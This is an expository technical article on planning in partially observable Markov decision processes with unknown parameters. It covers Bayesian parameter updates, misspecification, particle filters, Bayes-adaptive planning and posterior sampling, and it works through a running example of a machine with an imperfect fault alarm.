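# Planning with an unknown system model: Bayesian learning of parameters in partially observable decision problems and when the posterior is consistent

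## What does an agent face when it knows neither the state nor the model?

Planning with an unknown system model means choosing successive actions in a system whose state the agent cannot see and whose workings it knows only in part. *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the hidden state with a doctor who sees symptoms but not the illness, and who may do best to order another test before treating anything. The doctor in this example knows how often each illness produces each symptom. Without that knowledge, the doctor would know neither the present state nor the probabilities that govern it. In the Bayesian approach, the agent represents its uncertainty about both with a probability distribution, which it updates by Bayes' rule as observations come in.

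The formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a and a set of observations o. In each step the agent picks an action, and the system moves from state s to state s′ with the transition probability P(s′ | s, a). The new state then produces an observation with the observation probability Z(o | s′). The agent sees the observation but not the state. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action. Each step also carries a cost c(s, a), and the agent wants to minimise the expected value of

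c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks later costs. With γ = 0.95, a cost twenty steps away counts for 36 per cent of its face value. Many authors, Ross and colleagues among them, work with rewards and maximise. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so nothing of substance changes.

### A machine with a hidden fault

A machine is either working or faulty, and it starts out working. The agent has two actions. "Run" makes a working machine faulty with probability 0.1 and leaves a faulty machine faulty. "Repair" makes the next state working for certain. After each step, an alarm sounds with probability 0.2 if the machine is now working and with probability θ if it is now faulty. Faults and repairs both cost money, so the agent would like to repair the machine only when it is faulty. The agent knows every part of this model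 except θ.

Smallwood and Sondik used machine maintenance as an example in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973). They also showed that, with finitely many steps left, the best achievable payoff is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the state probabilities.

Suppose for now that the agent knows that θ = 0.8. Its only other information is the history, the record of its actions and observations so far. The history gets longer with every step, but the agent can summarize it in a state belief b, where b(s) is the probability that the system is now in state s, given the history. The belief is a sufficient statistic for the decision, because two histories that lead to the same belief also lead to the same probabilities for everything that can happen next, whatever the agent does. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026)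 uses this fact to restate the POMDP as an ordinary decision process whose states are beliefs.

The belief update has two parts. The agent first predicts where its action has taken the system:

b̃(s′) = Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

It then corrects the prediction by the observation o that it receives:

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′) b̃(s′) / p(o | b, a), with p(o | b, a) = Σₛ′ Z(o | s′) b̃(s′)

The divisor p(o | b, a) is the probability the agent assigned to the observation before it arrived. It only makes the new belief sum to one when the model is known, but when the model is unknown, the agent can also use it to tell good candidate models from bad ones.

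The agent's belief about the machine is a single number, the probability of a fault. It starts at 0, and after one run the predicted probability is 0.1. If the alarm sounds, the updated probability is 0.8 × 0.1 divided by (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), which is 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. If the alarm stays silent, it is 0.02/0.74, or about 0.03. The detector catches four faults in five, but after a single alarm the machine is still more likely to be working than not, because faults are rare and the alarm also sounds one time in five when there is no fault.

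A hidden state makes planning hard even before an unknown model adds to the difficulty. When the state is visible and every probability is known, dynamic programming finds the best plan in time of order K⁴, where K bounds the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon, according to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*. When the state is hidden, the agent has to plan over a continuum of beliefs. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finite-horizon planning in a known POMDP is PSPACE-complete, a result that *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026) starts from. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and researchers widely expect the hardest of them to need more than polynomial time.

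### Unknown probabilities

Now suppose the agent again does not know the value of θ. In general, θ is a vector of all the unknown numbers, and the transition and observation probabilities are functions of it, P_θ and Z_θ. The machine has six probabilities: the chance of a fault after each of the four combinations of state and action, and two alarm rates. The agent knows five of them, but in other problems it may know none.

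The agent starts with a candidate set Θ, which contains every parameter vector it considers possible. Before observing anything, it places a probability distribution over Θ, called the prior. Updating the prior with Bayes' rule over t steps gives the parameter posterior μₜ. The prior can be based on existing information. Ross and colleagues point out that manufacturers often specify confidence intervals for the accuracy of their sensors, and a data sheet with such intervals would help the owner of the alarm choose a prior.

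A conjecture is a candidate that the agent is considering or currently planning with. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term prominently in its study of how to defend a computer network against an intruder. The defender draws a conjecture from its posterior at every step and chooses its next action as if the conjecture were true.

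When θ is unknown, the same history gives a different state belief under each candidate value of θ. Tan and Xu (2026), in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, therefore define a separate belief for each θ. The table follows the machine through one history under two candidates and gives the probability of a fault after each step.

| Step | If θ = 0.5 | If θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Run, alarm | 0.22 | 0.31 |
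| Run, alarm | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Run, no alarm | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Repair, alarm or not | 0 | 0 |

After two alarms, the case for repair is good if the agent assumes θ = 0.8 and about even if it assumes θ = 0.5. After one further step without an alarm, the agent that assumes θ = 0.8 has the weaker case for repair, because silence is stronger evidence against a fault when the detector is good. Uncertainty about θ therefore adds to uncertainty about the state. Uncertainty about the state also makes θ harder to learn, because an alarm from a machine that may or may not be faulty is poor evidence about how often the alarm catches faults.

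An agent that knows neither the state nor the model can treat both as a single unknown state. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes the parameters θ as additional unobservable states, so that the agent tracks a joint distribution over the physical state and θ. This reduction is exact and gives a larger POMDP with no unknown probabilities. Because the machine keeps changing, old evidence about its condition becomes outdated, whereas θ is fixed and evidence about it can accumulate over thousands of steps. It therefore makes sense to ask where the posterior over θ ends up, even though the belief about the state will normally keep changing for as long as the machine runs.

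### When the truth is not among the candidates

An agent is correctly specified if the true parameter vector lies in Θ, and misspecified otherwise. If Θ = {0.5, 0.8} and the true θ is 0.8, the machine's owner is correctly specified. If the true θ is 0.6, the owner is misspecified. Data alone cannot correct this, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a value with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability. Errors in the part of the model that is assumed known have the same effect. If false alarms occur with probability 0.3 but the model assumes 0.2, no candidate describes the machine, even if one has the correct θ.

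Hammar and colleagues describe a less tidy case. A defender detects an intrusion and blocks incoming connections at the gateway. Under every model the defender considers, this stops the intruder. But the intruder has installed a backdoor that uses outgoing connections. This possibility is missing from the defender's candidate set, not just assigned a low probability.

Such gaps are ordinary. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, trace them to two sources: systematic biases such as overconfidence, and deliberate simplification by people who know that the real environment is too complex to write down. In both cases the agent needs some measure of how wrong a candidate is. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the expected log ratio between the true probability of an observation and the model's probability of it. For a true distribution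 q and a model p,

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_y q(y) ln [ q(y) / p(y) ]

It is zero when the two distributions agree, positive when they differ, and infinite when the model rules out something that can happen.

In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, an agent observes tosses of a fair coin but considers only 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as possible probabilities of heads. Their KL divergences from the truth are 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511, so 0.6 is closest to the truth, although it is also wrong. Over n tosses, the log of the likelihood ratio between the true coin and a candidate averages n times the divergence. After 100 tosses, that average corresponds to odds of about 8 to 1 against 0.6, which chance could easily mask, and about 10²² to 1 against 0.9. KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping its arguments changes its value. It is 0.511 if the coin is fair and the model assigns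 heads a probability of 0.9, but 0.368 if the true probability is 0.9 and the model assigns 0.5.

The same formula, applied to the machine, shows how slowly an agent may learn when the state is hidden. Suppose the machine starts out working and the agent runs it once. If the true θ is 0.8, the alarm sounds with probability 0.26; under the candidate value 0.5, this probability is 0.23. The divergence is 0.0025. If the agent could see that the machine was faulty, it would compare 0.8 with 0.5 directly, and the divergence would be 0.19, nearly eighty times as large.

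### Where the problem comes from

Control engineers were the first to study this problem. In *Dual control theory. I*, Feldbaum (1960) introduced the idea of a controller that must steer a system and learn about it at the same time. His *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964) described a control that mixes "trial actions of a cognitive nature" with directive ones that bring the system to the required state. In the same period, Åström (1965) developed the theory for hidden states in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. Machine learning later took up Feldbaum's idea as Bayesian reinforcement learning, as Klenske and Hennig (2015) recount in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*. They see foresight as the core of the idea, because a dual controller also accounts for what its present action will let it observe later,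 whereas ordinary adaptive control uses only past observations. Most of the early work in machine learning assumed a visible state, and Ross and colleagues extended it to hidden states.

Economists studied the same problem to find out what people believe after they have stopped learning. In *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, Easley and Kiefer (1988) showed that under general conditions the beliefs of an agent who controls a process converge, but not always to the true parameter. Stopping short of the truth can be optimal when getting more information means giving up reward. Another line of economic work, going back to the 1970s, allowed agents to hold wrong theories. According to Esponda and Pouzo, this work long lacked a link to statistics, where Berk had shown in 1966 how a Bayesian posterior behaves when none of the candidate models is true. Their *Equilibrium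 in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) provides a link for agents whose actions change a state they can observe.

### Updating, planning and convergence

The agent's predicament contains three questions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

To update its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule, the agent needs the probability of each observation under each candidate θ. That probability depends on the agent's belief about the state, which itself depends on θ, so an exact update requires a separate state belief for every candidate. This is trivial with two candidates but not with a continuum of them.

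A planning algorithm for a POMDP takes one set of probabilities as input, but the posterior covers many. The agent can plan with one conjectured set for a while, or it can plan with the whole posterior and account for the value of what it will learn, which takes much more computation. Tan and Xu bound the total shortfall of their algorithm by a sum of four separate terms: one for errors in the estimated model, one for errors in tracking the state, and two for shortcuts in planning.

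In textbook statistics, the observer's beliefs do not affect the data, as with coin tosses. Here, the agent's beliefs guide its actions, and its actions affect the data from which it updates those beliefs. For example, the machine's owner decides whether to run or repair it, and after a repair the alarm sounds with probability 0.2 under every candidate, so that step carries no information about θ. Even if the agent applies Bayes' rule perfectly, its posterior may therefore settle on the truth, settle on the best of several wrong candidates, or not settle at all.

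## How does the agent update its beliefs about parameters when the state is hidden?

The exact update keeps a separate state belief for each candidate θ and uses the probability of the whole observation sequence under that θ.

### The exact likelihood

Let a₀ be the first action, o₁ the observation that follows it, and so on up to oₜ. By the chain rule, that probability is a product of one-step predictions, each conditional on the history before it. Since the state belief b^θ is a sufficient statistic under θ, each factor is the divisor of the belief update, computed with that candidate's own probabilities and belief:

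p_θ(o | b, a) = Σₛ′ Z_θ(o | s′) Σₛ P_θ(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The product of these factors is the exact likelihood:

Lₜ(θ) = p_θ(o₁ | b^θ₀, a₀) × p_θ(o₂ | b^θ₁, a₁) × … × p_θ(oₜ | b^θₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The agent does not have to recompute the product at every step. It multiplies yesterday's posterior by today's factor and rescales:

μₜ(θ) = μₜ₋₁(θ) p_θ(oₜ | b^θₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) / Σ_θ′ μₜ₋₁(θ′) p_θ′(oₜ | b^θ′ₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

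If Θ is a continuum, an integral replaces the sum. After scoring the candidates, the agent updates the state belief for each one using that candidate's probabilities. Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2021) use this recursion in *Online Learning for Unknown Partially Observable MDPs* for an agent that knows the observation probabilities but not the transition probabilities. They point out that if the agent could see the state, the belief for every candidate would put all its weight on that state, and the recursion would reduce to the usual one for visible states.

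The same likelihood is also a sum over all the paths that the hidden state could have taken. In *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2023) write it both as this sum and as a product of matrices, with one matrix per step. With two states and 100 steps, the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, but the product needs only about 100 small matrix multiplications. The belief update computes this product one step at a time and rescales the result at each step. The likelihood is the product of the scale factors. Programs usually add the logarithms of these factors, because their product soon becomes too small for a computer to store.

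### Why the agent's own choices drop out

The history also contains actions, and the agent chose them in the light of its posterior. One might expect the update to need a correction for this. It needs none. Tang and colleagues split the probability of a history into a policy part and an environment part:

P_θ(history) = [ π(a₀ | h₀) × π(a₁ | h₁) × … ] × Lₜ(θ)

Here hₖ is the history up to step k, and π(aₖ | hₖ) is the probability that the agent's policy picks aₖ after that history. The policy can use the posterior, but the posterior is computed from the prior and the history. If the agent also draws a conjecture at random, the draw depends on the true θ only through the history. So the bracket has the same value for every candidate and cancels from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule.

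Suppose the machine's owner repairs whenever the posterior on some value of θ passes 0.6. Once the history has brought the posterior past that point, the owner repairs whatever the true θ is, so the decision to repair adds no information about θ beyond what the history already gave.

The argument fails if whoever picked the actions knew more than the history contains. Suppose the owner learns from an old logbook kept by a mechanic who could hear the bearings grind. The mechanic repaired mostly faulty machines, so a "repair" entry is evidence of a fault. The mechanic's choice probabilities then depend on the hidden state, so they belong inside the sum over states and the owner cannot drop them.

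The probability of the action cancels, but the action still determines which transition probabilities enter the next factor, and therefore how much the candidates' predictions can differ.

### Two alarms

Let Θ = {0.5, 0.9}, with prior probability 1/2 on each. The machine starts out working, the agent runs it twice, and the alarm sounds both times. As before, a run makes a working machine faulty with probability 0.1, and the false-alarm rate is 0.2.

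Before the first alarm, the probability of a fault is 0.1 under both candidate values of θ. The probability of an alarm is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.23 under θ = 0.5, and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 under θ = 0.9. After the alarm, the posterior probability of θ = 0.9 is 0.27/(0.23 + 0.27) = 0.54. The state beliefs under the two values now differ, so the second step uses a separate state belief for each.

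| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the first alarm | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Posterior after it | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Fault belief after it | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Fault belief after the second run, before the alarm | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Probability of the second alarm | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Posterior after it | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Fault belief after it | 0.51 | 0.75 |

The first alarm multiplies the odds of θ = 0.9 against θ = 0.5 by 1.17, and the second multiplies them by 1.66. The second has a larger effect because the first alarm makes a fault more likely under both candidates, so the chance of another alarm depends more on the true-alarm rate θ. The probability of a fault also rises more under θ = 0.9. Together the two alarms multiply the odds by 1.95. If the agent had seen that the machine was faulty at both alarms, the factor would have been (0.9/0.5)² = 3.24.

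The agent now holds a joint distribution over θ and the state. Averaged over both candidates, the probability of a fault is 0.67, but this average doesn't show how the agent's belief about the detector depends on its belief about the machine. If the machine is still working after two alarms, it was working all along, because running never repairs it. Both alarms were therefore false, and false alarms have the same rate under either candidate, so the odds on θ would return to even. If the machine is faulty, the probability of θ = 0.9 is 0.74. The exact update tracks this dependence by keeping a separate state belief for each candidate.

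### One state belief for all candidates

Conjectural Online Learning, the method that Hammar and colleagues developed for network defence, updates the posterior in a simpler way:

μₜ(θ) ∝ P(oₜ | θ, bₜ₋₁) μₜ₋₁(θ)

The belief bₜ₋₁ has no superscript θ because it is the same for every candidate. At each step the defender uses it to score all the candidates, then computes the next belief once, from the history and a conjectured strategy for the attacker. This shared state belief is a plug-in belief, meaning that the agent computes it under one model and uses it in the formula for all the others.

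For the machine, the first step gives the same result because both candidates start with a fault belief of 0. In the second step, the agent must choose which candidate's belief to use. The table gives the result for each choice, including a posterior-weighted average of the two.

| Fault belief carried into the second step | Second alarm if θ = 0.5 | Second alarm if θ = 0.9 | Posterior on 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
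| Each candidate's own (exact) | 0.289 | 0.480 | 0.661 |
| 0.22 for both, from the model θ = 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.407 | 0.623 |
| 0.33 for both, from the model θ = 0.9 | 0.320 | 0.480 | 0.638 |
| 0.28 for both, the weighted average | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.632 |

All three shortcuts understate the evidence for 0.9. The average does so even though 0.28 is the correct overall probability of a fault at that point, because a single number leaves out the fact that a fault is more likely if the detector is good. The error is only two to four percentage points in this example, but the agent multiplies such factors at every step, so errors in the same direction can accumulate along with the evidence.

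A more serious difficulty is that the correct parameter value can still give wrong predictions when the agent combines it with a state belief computed from a different value. Suppose the true θ is 0.9, but the agent tracks the machine's state using θ = 0.5. After the first alarm, the true probability of a second is 0.48. Combining θ = 0.9 with the agent's plug-in belief gives 0.41. Getting 0.48 from that belief would require θ = 1.15, which is impossible because θ is a probability.

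The two updates agree whenever every candidate gives the same belief about the state, or when differences between these beliefs cannot affect the probability of the next observation. The beliefs are the same if the state is visible, on the first step from a common starting belief, and on the first run after a repair, when the fault probability is 0 under every candidate. The differences have no effect if the action sets the next state regardless of the present one, as "repair" does. Frequent repairs therefore keep the plug-in error small for this machine, but they do not undo errors already in the posterior. In other cases, the plug-in score is generally exact only for the candidate whose model produced the belief.

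Hammar and colleagues justify the product of plug-in factors on the grounds that, given the belief, the next observation is independent of the earlier history. This independence holds under the model that generated the belief. Under a different θ, the earlier history still contains information about the state that the plug-in belief weights incorrectly, so the plug-in product cannot in general replace the exact product. One can still read the plug-in rule as a proper Bayesian update for another statistical model that treats the beliefs as given inputs, as in a regression. The sections on convergence examine what the update converges to under that model.

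How much computation the shortcut saves depends on the representation. With a handful of discrete states it saves little, because computing a candidate's prediction already takes most of the computation needed to update its belief. With a large state space, where a belief may consist of thousands of samples, updating one belief takes far less computation than updating one per candidate. An agent can also act on a single belief without using it to score the candidates. Tan and Xu track the state under one fitted model, which they hold fixed over periods of doubling length, but they choose that model by the likelihood of the entire history under each candidate.

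### Grids

If Θ is finite, the agent can run the exact recursion. With N candidates and |S| states, it stores N state beliefs and performs on the order of N|S|² operations per step. For the machine with only θ unknown, a grid of 99 values from 0.01 to 0.99 takes very little computation. If all six of the machine's probabilities were unknown, ten values for each would give a million candidates. A grid also makes misspecification almost certain, since the true value will normally lie between two grid points, although on a fine grid the nearest point may be good enough.

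Tang and colleagues avoid the grid by drawing samples from a continuous posterior. They use a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that follows the slope of the log posterior to make long moves that still have a good chance of acceptance. Being able to evaluate the likelihood at any given θ is enough for this, and the chain of matrix products makes that possible. Each new θ requires a pass through the whole record, but in their setting the agent updates its posterior only at the end of each episode, so it does not have to make these passes at every action.

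### Counts

The update is much simpler when the state is visible. The agent can represent its uncertainty about a set of probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters behave like counts of past outcomes. With two outcomes, this is a beta distribution. A uniform prior on θ corresponds to one imaginary alarm and one imaginary silence. Each real alarm from a faulty machine adds one to the alarm count, and the posterior is always another Dirichlet distribution. The estimate of θ is the alarm count divided by the total count.

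When the state is hidden, the agent does not know which count to raise. An alarm adds to the count for faulty machines only if the machine was faulty. Ross and colleagues solve this by considering every state sequence that could have occurred. Each sequence has its own definite counts, and the posterior is a mixture of the resulting Dirichlet distributions, weighted by how probable each sequence is. For the machine with a uniform prior on θ, two runs and two alarms give this mixture:

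| State after each run | Weight | Alarms, silences when faulty | Estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working, working | 0.43 | 1, 1 | 0.50 |
| Working, faulty | 0.12 | 2, 1 | 0.67 |
| Faulty, faulty | 0.45 | 3, 1 | 0.75 |

To get the weight in the last row, the agent multiplies the 0.1 probability of an immediate fault by 1/2 for the first alarm and by 2/3 for the second. The second factor is larger because, along this path, the first alarm has already raised the estimate of θ. The result is 0.033, which is 45 per cent of the total over the three rows. The mean of θ under the mixture is 0.63.

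Ross and colleagues call the combination of a state and a set of counts a hyperstate. Treating the counts as part of the hidden state turns the problem into a Bayes-adaptive POMDP, in which the agent can, in principle, also plan. To update its belief exactly, the agent considers every possible next state for each hyperstate with positive weight, multiplies the weight by the probabilities that the current counts imply, and then raises the matching counts. After t steps there are at most |S|^(t+1) hyperstates, which is about two billion for two states and 30 steps. The actual number can be much smaller because state sequences that end in the same state with the same counts merge. For the machine with only θ unknown, the number grows at most quadratically. Merging helps much less when many probabilities are unknown.

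Ross and colleagues therefore propose to keep only K hyperstates, and they give three ways to choose them. The agent can draw them at random in proportion to their weight. It can keep the K most probable ones, which minimizes the total absolute difference from the exact belief but biases the belief. Or it can pick a spread of hyperstates, using an upper limit on how much future reward can differ between two sets of counts. Under the second method, if the agent keeps the two most probable rows of the table, the mean of θ hardly moves, from 0.632 to 0.627, but the probability that the machine is now faulty falls from 0.57 to 0.51.

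### Particles

The random choice of hyperstates is a kind of particle filter, the standard tool for tracking a hidden state when exact calculation would take too much computing. A particle is one complete guess at the unknowns. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018) describe the procedure for hyperstates in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs*. The agent moves every particle forward at random according to the model, weights each one by the probability it assigns to the actual observation, then draws a new set in proportion to the weights. If the starting weights are equal and sum to one, the new weights sum to an estimate of the observation's predictive probability, and the product of these sums over time estimates the likelihood of the history.

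*Sequential Bayesian inference for implicit hidden Markov models and current limitations* (2015) reports that early attempts to learn parameters by including θ in each particle alongside the state were generally unsuccessful. The state changes at every step, so copies of the same particle soon differ in their states, but they all keep the same θ. Resampling can therefore eliminate values of θ but cannot introduce new ones, and *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) treats this degeneracy as a necessary consequence of the method.

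Resampling eliminates parameter values even when the data contain no information about θ. If 1,000 particles start with 1,000 different values of θ and the observations favour none of them, a single redraw with replacement misses each value with probability 0.37, so about 630 values survive. About 20 remain after 100 steps, and it takes about 2,000 steps on average until only one is left. The filter then assigns all its probability to that value, although the agent has learned nothing about θ. Informative observations speed up this loss. According to *The Extended Parameter Filter* (2013), the problem is especially severe when there are many parameters, because a fixed number of particles covers the set of candidate values thinly from the start.

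One remedy, which Liu and West proposed in 2001, lets θ make small random moves as if it were a slowly changing state. This restores variety, but the agent now estimates a drifting parameter, and *The Extended Parameter Filter* warns that this can bias the estimates. It instead proposes approximating the posterior over θ by a summary of fixed size, which the filter can update at each step.

Another remedy is to redraw each particle's θ from its distribution given that particle's past states. This takes little computation in models with suitable summary statistics, such as Dirichlet counts, because each particle can carry the summary instead of its whole path. Redrawing θ at every step does not prevent degeneracy, however, because the summaries are still resampled along with the particles. After a while, all the particles descend from a few ancestors, so they contain only a few versions of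 the machine's early states, even if the data leave those states uncertain. Chopin, Iacobucci and colleagues (2010) raise this objection in *On Particle Learning* and attribute the danger of degeneracy to the filter's exponential forgetting of its past simulations. The objection applies equally to particles that carry counts. They can look varied because their recent counts differ, but their counts from the first few hundred steps all come from a handful of guessed histories.

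The problem was especially clear for Katt and colleagues, whose particles also include a guess at the model's structure, meaning which features of the state influence which others. The structure stays fixed within a particle, and the filter tended to converge on a single structure, which did not match the true posterior. They fix this by occasionally generating new particles from the full history. Starting from some model, they draw a state sequence that fits the observations, then a model that fits the state sequence, and repeat. This recovers structures that the filter had lost, but the full history must be processed each time.

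Most reliable methods have a drawback of this kind. SMC², which runs a particle filter over the state for each of many candidate parameters, avoids the collapse, but *Uniform convergence over time of a nested particle filtering scheme* (2016) says it requires too much computation for long series of observations because it is not recursive. The paper's nested scheme also keeps a set of candidate parameters, each with its own belief about the state, as the exact update does, but it is recursive, so the agent can discard old observations. When the state has only a few possible values, as with the machine, the agent can compute the beliefs about the state exactly and needs particles only for θ.

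## How can the agent plan with a posterior instead of a model?

After the two alarms, the machine's owner puts probability 0.34 on θ = 0.5 and 0.66 on θ = 0.9. Suppose the owner repairs the machine once the fault belief reaches 0.6. This rule uses a single fault belief, but each value of θ gives a different one, so the decision depends on how the owner uses the posterior over θ.

| What the owner plans with | Fault belief | Action |
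|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 0.67 | Repair |
| More probable candidate, θ = 0.9 | 0.75 | Repair |
| Random draw that gives θ = 0.9 (probability 0.66) | 0.75 | Repair |
| Random draw that gives θ = 0.5 (probability 0.34) | 0.51 | Run |

The average is the correct probability of a fault given everything the owner knows, so it gives the right expected cost for the present step. But the owner would also learn different things from the two actions. A repair leaves the posterior on θ unchanged. If the owner runs the machine again, a third alarm raises the probability that θ = 0.9 from 0.66 to 0.80, and silence lowers it to 0.44. This matters for later decisions because an owner who knew that θ = 0.9 would repair after two alarms in a row, while one who knew that θ = 0.5 would wait for a third, which brings the fault belief to 0.76.

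The last three rows of the table are examples of certainty equivalence, where the agent picks one parameter vector and acts as if it were true. Such an agent may still give up immediate reward to learn about the state, like the doctor who orders another test, because the state is hidden even in a known model. But it never does so to learn about θ, because its plan treats θ as known.

### Treating the parameters as part of the state

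The Bayes-adaptive POMDP, which makes the counts part of the hidden state, avoids certainty equivalence. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018), in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, write χ(s, a, s′, o) for the number of times that action a in state s has led to state s′ and observation o. The probability of that outcome is its share of the counts:

P(s′, o | s, χ, a) = χ(s, a, s′, o) / Σ χ(s, a, s″, o″)

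where the sum runs over all next states s″ and observations o″. The matching count then goes up by one.

Because the counts change along every imagined future, the plan accounts for the agent's own learning. The cost of running the machine now includes the cost of all later steps, which the owner will handle better after learning how good the detector is. An agent following the optimal plan therefore explores deliberately, but only as far as the expected savings under the prior justify the cost of the information, and it needs no separate bonus for trying new things.

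The difficulty is computational, since there are infinitely many possible sets of counts. Earlier work either cut the problem down to a finite one, which was still very large, or searched a few steps ahead from the current belief. Katt and colleagues instead adapt POMCP, a planner for known POMDPs that builds its search tree from random simulations. Their version, BA-POMCP, starts each simulation by drawing a state and a set of counts from the current belief. At every simulated step it draws transition and observation probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution that the counts define, uses them to draw the next state and observation, and raises the matching count. Inside the tree, the planner chooses the action with the highest value of

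Q(h, a) + c √( log(N(h) + 1) / N(h, a) )

where h is the simulated history, Q(h, a) is the average reward so far from taking a after h, and N counts visits. The second term favours actions that few simulations have tried. Beyond the edge of the tree, the simulation continues with random actions. When the time is up, the agent takes the action with the best average.

The square-root term makes the planner explore possible plans inside the computer. Exploration of the real machine comes from the counts.

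Each simulation changes the counts, so it needs its own copy. There are |S|² × |A| × |O| counts, which is 16 for the machine but ten million for a problem with 1,000 states, two actions and five observations. Katt and colleagues report that this copying becomes the bottleneck in larger problems. Their main remedy is to draw one complete model at the start of each simulation and use it until the end, so the counts don't change and don't need to be copied.

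Drawing θ once per simulation gives simulated histories the same distribution as updating the counts at each step. For example, with a uniform prior on θ and a machine that stays faulty, the counts give two alarms a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. A single draw gives the average of θ² over the uniform distribution, which is also 1/3. Katt and colleagues prove that, in general, the distribution of simulated histories converges to the one that the counts give as the number of simulations grows. The planner also still accounts for the value of information. Each simulation has a fixed θ, but the planner chooses actions from the history alone. The simulations that reach the branch "alarm, alarm" mostly have a high θ, and their values of θ follow the posterior after two alarms.

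This result guarantees a solution to the planning problem, given the prior and enough simulations, but it does not guarantee that the agent will learn θ. Katt and colleagues warn that although the true counts, which the agent never sees, settle on the true proportions, the agent's belief about the counts might not.

### One draw per episode

Posterior sampling requires much less planning. The agent repeats four steps:

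1. Draw one parameter vector θ̃ from the posterior.
2. Compute the optimal policy for θ̃.
3. Follow that policy for a whole episode, using the state belief computed under θ̃.
4. Update the posterior and draw again.

Here the agent uses a single drawn model to choose its real actions for the whole episode, whereas BA-POMCP with fixed draws uses thousands of models for one decision. In the third step, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues give the policy the belief implied by θ̃ rather than the average belief over all candidates, because the policy is optimal only for an agent that takes θ̃ to be true, and such an agent would hold the belief that θ̃ implies.

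In posterior sampling, exploration comes from the randomness of the draws. With probability 0.34, the machine's owner draws θ = 0.5, under which a repair looks premature, so the owner keeps running the machine and learns about the detector as a side effect. As the posterior concentrates, unusual draws become rare and exploration decreases without a preset schedule.

The usual measure of such a method is its regret, the total amount by which it does worse than an agent that knew θ from the start and planned optimally. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average regret per step goes to zero.

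The analysis starts from a simple observation. If the true θ comes from the prior, then, given the history, the true θ and the drawn θ̃ have the same distribution. On average, the best achievable reward is therefore the same in both models. Let V(π, θ) be the expected reward of policy π in model θ, and let π̃ be the optimal policy for θ̃. The expected regret of an episode is then

E[ V(π̃, θ̃) − V(π̃, θ) ]

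The agent loses reward only to the extent that the drawn model overestimates the reward of the policy the agent is following. Tang and colleagues let the reward depend only on observations and actions, so a model that is wrong about the expected reward is also wrong about the observations. Whenever the agent loses reward because of a wrong model, it therefore also gets evidence against that model. The argument fails for a misspecified agent, because the models it draws can never have the same distribution as the true model.

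#### Long-run average cost

PSRL-POMDP, the algorithm of Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues, applies posterior sampling to a single run of T steps without restarts. Only the transition probabilities are unknown, and the benchmark is the lowest possible long-run average cost. When the set of candidate models is finite, each episode is twice as long as the one before, so the agent samples a model about 20 times in a million steps.

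In this case the regret is at most H log T plus a constant, where H bounds how much the starting belief can change total future cost. The logarithm comes from the number of episodes, each of which can add up to H to the regret. The constant covers the episodes in which the agent draws the wrong parameters from the posterior, and the probability of such a draw falls exponentially with time.

The result requires the strong condition that, after every possible history, any two candidates' predictions for the next observation differ by at least a fixed Kullback-Leibler divergence. The machine example does not meet this condition even if the owner is uncertain only about how often faults occur, because all candidates make the same prediction after a repair.

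For a continuous candidate set, the regret is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The average loss per step shrinks like T^(−1/3), so the agent needs eight times as many steps to halve it. Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues prove this by further assuming that the state belief under the drawn model approaches the true belief at a given rate, and that there is an estimator of the transition probabilities whose error shrinks with the number of visits to each state and action. The agent cannot count these visits, so it uses their expected number, given the history, to decide when to end an episode.

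Tang and colleagues object that finding such an estimator is often one of the main difficulties of learning in a POMDP, and that the other assumptions are complicated and impossible to verify. The objection is serious because the assumption about beliefs is that the agent's errors about the state will shrink, which is much of what a theorem should prove. The T^(2/3) result shows how fast regret falls if learning works, but doesn't establish the conditions under which it works.

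#### Repeated episodes

Tang and colleagues' own algorithm, PS4POMDPs, is for problems that restart every H steps, where H is now the length of an episode. Both the transition and the observation probabilities may be unknown. With no condition on the POMDP, the expected regret over K episodes grows like √K, but the factor multiplying √K can grow exponentially with H.

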